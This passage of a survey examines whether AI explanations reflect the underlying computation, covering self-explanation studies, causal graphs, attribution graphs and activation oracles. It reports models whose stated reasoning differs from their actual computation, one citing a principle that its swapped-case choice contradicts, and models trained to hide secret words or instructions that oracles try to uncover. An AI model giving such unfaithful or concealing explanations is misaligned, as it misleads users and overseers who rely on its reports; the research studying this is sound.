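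The researchers then ran larger tests with language models as judges. To stop a judge from scoring well by accepting everything, they gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that were easy and hard to judge from the answer alone. Reasoning from more accurate models often made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing reasoning. Adding new information helped, through fact-checking for factual questions and comparison with other attempts at the same problem for maths, but changing the style or adding expressions of confidence did not. This fits the rival-model example, in which the nurse could not have learned from better wording which equation was true. The judges agreed only moderately with the students, so the results of the larger tests may not fully apply to people.

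### Who audits an "auditable" chain?

Some recent systems promise causal chains that a user can inspect. Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, describe one for questions about whether a change would make some outcome more or less likely. It has no written causal model to start with, so a language model builds one for each question:

1. The language model picks out the proposed change and the outcome.
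2. It proposes effects of the change, then effects of those effects, and keeps those that seem to lead towards the outcome.
3. For each link in a resulting chain, it judges whether actively increasing the cause would move the effect in the stated direction. The system multiplies the scores for the links and drops chains that score too low.
4. The system weighs the remaining chains for "more" against those for "less".

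If the chains conflict or are weak, the language model takes them as input and generates its own answer, which can override the graph. The displayed chains do not determine the result in those cases, so a user would need to know when this has happened. In step 3, which is called an audit, a language model evaluates links that a language model proposed, without checking them against any data.

The paper's example shows that such an audit can guarantee little. When asked how the absence of new fatigue, discomfort or muscle aches affects the probability that a patient has Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, the system found three chains.

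| Chain starting from "no new symptoms" | Effect on the probability of Chagas |
|---|---|
| Lowers overall health, and better health raises the probability of Chagas | Less likely |
| Raises risk factors for Chagas, which raise its probability | More likely |
| Raises risk factors, which raise the probability of infection, which lowers the probability of Chagas | Less likely |

The system gave the expected answer, "less", but both chains that support it contain nonsense. Having no symptoms doesn't make someone's health worse, and a higher probability of infection can't make an infectious disease less likely. The links still received scores of about 0.9 to 1.0.

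If a doctor corrected one error by reversing the link from infection to Chagas, two of the three chains would point to "more". The scores are so close that the graph would probably then give the wrong answer. The original answer was therefore right for a wrong reason, a problem Fok and Weld describe, even though the system presents its reasons as audited.

Lan and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than other ways of prompting the same language models. With one model, 81.5% of answers to the medical questions were correct, compared with 60.5% for the best alternative. Those questions had two possible answers, and the figures come from the best of several attempts. The answer key was based on associations in patient records, so "more" was correct if the disease was more common among patients with the finding than among those without it. A system can therefore score well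 by knowing which symptoms go with which diseases, even if none of its causal links are correct. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that these labels only stand in for causal effects, and they advise against treating the output as a definite clinical conclusion.

Writing out the chains still lets readers check the reasoning. Almost anyone can see that a likely infection doesn't make an infectious disease unlikely, but a reader given only the word "less" couldn't spot that mistake. The paper includes no test of whether users notice such errors, and a label that marks every link as already checked gives them less reason to look.

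## What changes when the system is a language model with no written causal model?

Suppose the hospital replaces its program with a language model that reads a patient's notes and estimates the risk. The nurse asks why the score is 76, and the model replies that the drug level is high. She asks why the level is high, and it replies that the patient's kidneys are weak. The old program could have given the same replies, but it would have derived them from its equations. The language model generates each reply the same way it generated the score, by producing text that fits the conversation so far, so the replies are not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the score.

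A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from its actual computation, even for simple arithmetic. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when they traced the model's internal activity, they found that one pathway estimated the approximate total, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. The tracing method misses part of the computation, so it can't rule out carrying, but the model's explanation left out the steps the researchers did find.

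A language model with no written causal model makes the decision itself, so a developer has no query result to compare with its answers. The developer can make that comparison when the language model is only the front end to a causal model.

### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

Since nobody has a complete, readable record of what a language model computes, most tests of whether its explanations are faithful rely on its behaviour. If the model's explanation is that a patient's age decided the answer, changing the age should change the answer.

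In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models what would have to be different for them to give the opposite answer. In one task, the models used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other tasks were about house prices and heart disease. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases, few enough for the researchers to get each model's prediction for every one. They therefore knew which changes would reverse an answer and could check each explanation against the model's predictions.

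When the researchers simply asked for a change that would reverse the answer, the models usually gave one that worked. On the income task, 97% of the changes worked on average. But the changes were often far larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 responded 46% of the time with the largest house in the data set, the one with the most floors, bathrooms, bedrooms and floor area.

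When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on the income task fell to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest change only 15% of the time. The hospital program would be making similar mistakes if it told the nurse that a dose of 1 would have kept the alarm silent, which is true but useless, or that a dose of 45 would have, which is false because the dose has to be below 30.

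Mayne and colleagues tested whether one model's answers were too unstable for any explanation to be right. They reworded the income question in 50 ways, and 91% of the changes that had originally failed did so under all 50 wordings. The model's behaviour was mostly consistent, but the model didn't describe it correctly.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran a similar test on written text. Ten models classified film reviews, or judged how two sentences were logically related, and then edited the text to reverse their own answer. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The results are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues included very small models and didn't require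 the smallest possible edit.

Their most useful result for designing a dialogue came from comparing prompts. When the model had to identify the key reasons for its answer before editing those parts of the text, its edits were smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed its answer less often. A developer who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have chosen this prompt, although it made them less faithful.

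An edit that reverses a model's answer is also weak evidence of why the model gave that answer. If the model rewrites a glowing film review as a hostile one, its verdict will change no matter which words it originally relied on.

### How much does an explanation tell an observer?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion using a simulation task. A language model answers a question about one case and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer in a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

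score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the score is 10/30, or 33%. Explanations that made every prediction correct would score 100%, and misleading ones could score below zero.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, using five models as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores ranging from 11% to 37%. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide, but it doesn't establish that the information comes from inside the model, because a plausible explanation from anyone might help a predictor just as much.

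To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better than an outside model's in every family, and the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is small, since an outside model with no access to the first model's computation still delivered about nine-tenths of the benefit. These explanations may therefore be useful largely because language models tend to weigh the same facts in similar ways.

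Some explanations also did much worse than the average. Between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

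A user who had seen only the first answer might well have asked why the model followed that principle. The model could have given a thoughtful defence of inaction, which would have made the first answer more convincing even though the principle doesn't account for the model's choices.

None of these three studies tests what happens when a user asks "why?" a second time. They check whether an explanation fits the model's answers, but two very different computations can give the same answers, as the two hospital programs with different drug-level equations did. The predictors in the 2026 study were language models, so the study doesn't establish how much people would learn from the same explanations.

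### A causal graph of the model's concepts

One way to get beyond single replies is to build a reconstructed causal model of the language model. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, describe a method that does this for classification tasks. The variables are concepts that a person can understand, such as fever or sensitivity to light, and the last variable is the model's prediction. The method has four phases:

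1. **Label the examples.** The language model classifies a set of texts, such as patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The method uses these labels in place of the correct ones, because it is meant to explain the model and not the illness.
2. **Find the concepts.** The model looks at small batches of texts from each class and proposes concepts that distinguish them. For every text, it then records which classes each concept supports. A headache, for example, might support migraine and sinusitis but not influenza. The method drops concepts that are usually absent or that support every class equally.
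3. **Create more examples.** The model rewrites each text to change one concept, then rewrites the result to change another, and so on. It might turn "a strong headache that gets worse in the light" into a strong headache since this morning. The method keeps a new text only if the chosen concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed with it.
4. **Learn the graph.** An algorithm infers the causal links from the original and rewritten texts. It allows loops, since nobody knows in advance whether the model's concepts influence each other in both directions.

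The rewriting is the method's main advantage over learning a graph from ordinary records. Doctors can't remove one symptom from a patient to see what happens to the others, but a language model can easily write a description of the patient without that symptom.

There is no correct graph to compare the result with, so the researchers tested how well a variable's direct causes in the graph predicted its value, compared with other sets of concepts that left out at least one direct cause. The table shows the results for the language model's final prediction. The first number in each pair is the accuracy with the direct causes, and the second is the average accuracy with the other sets.

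| Language model | Diagnosing a disease | Judging a film review | Choosing the better of two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 67% vs 61% | 80% vs 77% | 79% vs 74% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% vs 59% | 84% vs 78% | 83% vs 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% vs 56% | 80% vs 75% | 64% vs 62% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The direct causes did better in every case, and they also did better at predicting the concepts themselves. However, the comparison favors the graph because the other sets could be of any size, and a set with only one concept will often predict badly. A harder test is whether the direct causes ranked among the three best sets. For the final prediction, they did in 50% to 100% of the trials, depending on the model and task. These rankings contradict the appendix's claim that no other set ever outperformed the direct causes.

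Good prediction also can't establish which way a link points, as with the machine fault and its warning light. If an arrow in the graph is reversed, a user who asks "why?" will get an effect presented as a cause.

Suppose a user learns that the model diagnosed migraine because of light sensitivity, and asks why it registered light sensitivity. The graph might point to another concept, such as headache. But Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested direct causes and did not verify longer causal chains like the one this user is following. They also rely on the language model to identify the concepts, rewrite the texts and judge the results. The model's record of which concepts are present comes from separate questions, so it may not match anything the model computed while making the diagnosis.

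The graphs are still useful for comparing models. All three models used nearly the same symptoms for the diseases, but the links between those symptoms differed. For film reviews, even the concepts differed. The method can therefore suggest what to investigate in a particular model. A user can test part of the suggestion by removing the mention of light from a description and checking whether the diagnosis changes. This tests the effect of the words, but not whether the model passes through the concepts in the graph's order.

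### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers found the two pathways for 36 + 59 by analyzing the model's internal activity. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, which traces how the words of one prompt influenced one output through intermediate steps.

The model's individual units make poor steps in an explanation, because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. So the researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. People work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

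To build a graph for a particular prompt, the researchers replace the model's units with the features that imitate them, adding a correction wherever the imitation is inaccurate so that the output matches the original model's. They also hold fixed the model's attention, which determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, words and corrections, so the graph can give each contribution a size, much as the hospital program divided the drug level's increase between dose and kidney function. Finally, the researchers remove the links that matter least and group similar features.

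One of their examples is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin", and a user can trace the answer backwards:

- Features that promote the word "Austin" led to the answer.
- They received input from features for Texas and from features that promote naming a capital.
- The Texas features received input from features for Dallas.

The user asks "why?" again at each step. The replies come from a calculation on this prompt, and the model doesn't write any of them.

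The researchers can also test a link by intervening on the original model. They switch off the Texas features, or replace them with the corresponding features for California, and run the rest of the computation. With the California features, the model answers "Sacramento". A different answer shows that the Texas features had an effect, but not that the effect took the route in the graph. To check the route, the researchers can measure whether the features in between change as the graph predicts.

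This kind of intervention changes an internal step while keeping the prompt the same, so it can distinguish between two explanations that predict identical answers to every prompt, which none of the behavioural tests can do.

The graphs miss a lot, however. In one of the smaller models the researchers studied, the version built from features gave the same next word as the original for only about half of the prompts without the corrections. The corrections make the output match, but nobody can interpret them. If a user's "why?" leads to a large correction, the interface should show that this part of the computation is unexplained, just as the hospital program should show that it has no equation for the dose.

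Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached a later point in the prompt, but not why the model drew on that word rather than another. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to explain attention in terms of pairs of features. This adds links a user could follow, but makes the graphs more complicated.

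The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a person needed hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The published examples are mostly successes, so they don't show what a typical user would find. A nurse couldn't use such a graph during a shift, although a specialist investigating a serious mistake might.

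### Models that read another model's activity

An activation oracle is much easier to use. It is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations (its internal values). In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. They run the original model on a prompt, record some of its activations, and add them to the oracle's activations at reserved places in the oracle's prompt. The rest of the oracle's prompt is a question, such as whether the text in the original prompt was positive.

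The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In these, it answers questions about the other model's instructions, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words that came just before or after the recorded activations.

To check the oracle's answers, the researchers needed models trained to hide information that the researchers already knew. They used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that looks inside the model. In another test, a model followed hidden instructions that it was trained not to reveal, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But on one of the three tests of hidden information, prompting the model cleverly worked better than the oracle.

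A further test showed that the oracle was doing more than recovering the prompt. The researchers trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then recorded the models' activations for a prompt containing only a name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for the openly available models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles could only have got these answers from the activations or by guessing, and an untrained copy of the model scored only about 5%.

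These results show that an oracle can find information that the other model doesn't reveal, but they are far from reliable. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often guesses wrongly and isn't trained to express uncertainty. If an oracle reported that the hospital's language model was relying on the patient's age, a nurse would have no known answer to check this against, so she couldn't tell whether it was a correct reading or a confident guess.

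Many of the answers that activation oracles give are too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of publicly released oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to be right or wrong. It also describes an attempt to reduce false answers by asking several times and keeping only answers that mostly agree. That should remove some random guesses, but it would keep any mistake that an oracle makes every time.

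It is also hard to interpret the absence of a concept from an oracle's answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and the oracle being able to verbalize it. The model may have used age even if the oracle's answer doesn't include it.

A user can ask an oracle "why?" as many times as they like, but the oracle can't trace its answer back to the step that caused it. Karvonen and colleagues concede that their method gives up the ability to examine mechanisms in detail. When they let an automated investigator question the oracle over several turns, the investigator's score did not improve.

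The difference between the methods is clearest when each is used to answer the same follow-up question. Suppose a user learns that information about Texas was active when the model answered "Austin", and asks why.

| Source of the answer | What the second "why?" gets | How the user could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own explanation | More text, which may be true | Check whether the model behaves as the text implies |
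| A concept-level causal graph | A link inferred from many other texts | Rewrite the prompt and see whether the answer changes |
| An attribution graph | The features that contributed on this prompt | Change those features and measure what follows |
| An activation oracle | More text, based on recorded activity | Use the answer as a hypothesis and intervene separately |

Of the four, only the attribution graph lets a user ask a second "why?" about an internal step and get a real answer, and only for the part of the computation the graph captures.

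### A model that teaches the user about itself

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model actively help users understand it better, an approach they call agentic interpretability. Over a conversation of many turns, the model works out what the user knows and misunderstands. It uses this to decide what to explain next, and may clarify something before the user asks.

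Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess program teaches a strong player a strategy that no human has discovered. It works out which ideas the player already understands, sets puzzles that go slightly beyond those ideas, and answers questions. In another, a model trained on the whole history of a software project points out patterns that its developers have missed.

This would solve a problem that the other methods don't address. An attribution graph may contain the right answer, but most people can't read one. A model that detected the nurse had confused the drug level with the dose could correct her before going further, which the hospital program can't do because its replies are fixed.

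The same adaptation makes the explanation depend on how the conversation goes. Suppose one nurse says she is worried about the patient's kidneys and another says she is worried about the dose. A language model that adapts to each of them may emphasise different causes, so they might leave with two different accounts of the same score. They could check the hospital program's explanations against its equations, but they might have nothing similar to settle which of the language model's accounts is right.

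Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that the user's questions become part of the method, so the explanation depends on which ones they happen to ask. This makes it hard to reproduce a result, compare two methods fairly, or find out what caused a difference. They add that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation behind the output, and that a model asked about its own limitations may invent things.

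Kim and colleagues had already conceded most of this. They warn that human responses are so entangled with the method that controlled comparisons are exceptionally difficult. They also write that "Models do not know why they behave as they do." They accept that the approach may miss important behaviour, and that methods that inspect the model directly may be better for high-stakes uses, especially if the model might be deceptive. A model's picture of the user could also change its behaviour in unwanted ways.

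They suggest that the model end with a fixed summary that people can share and criticise. This would help two users notice that they had heard different things. But the same model would write the summary, so it would probably repeat any false explanation from the conversation. They also suggest a simulation task after the conversation, which is a better check because it would show whether the user had learned something true about the model's behaviour, whichever path the conversation had taken.

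Zhu and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems in which several language models plan and act together. In such a system, an error in reading the input may cause no visible problem until another part fails several steps later. If the system kept a trace of the messages the models exchanged and the tools they used, a user could ask a real second "why?" without looking inside any of the models. The trace would lead back from the failed action to the message that prompted it, much as MYCIN's history tree led back to a rule. According to the paper, few deployed systems keep such detailed records. The trace also would not show how a single model turned one message into another.

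Getting past that point requires connecting the conversation to the model's internal activity. Kim and colleagues imagine researchers talking to a model while switching off or strengthening parts of it, as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. The researcher could ask what a group of features does, have the model predict what will happen without them, and then switch them off. If the prediction failed, the researcher would know the explanation was wrong, however well the model had taught it. Kim and colleagues propose this for future research and report no experiment.
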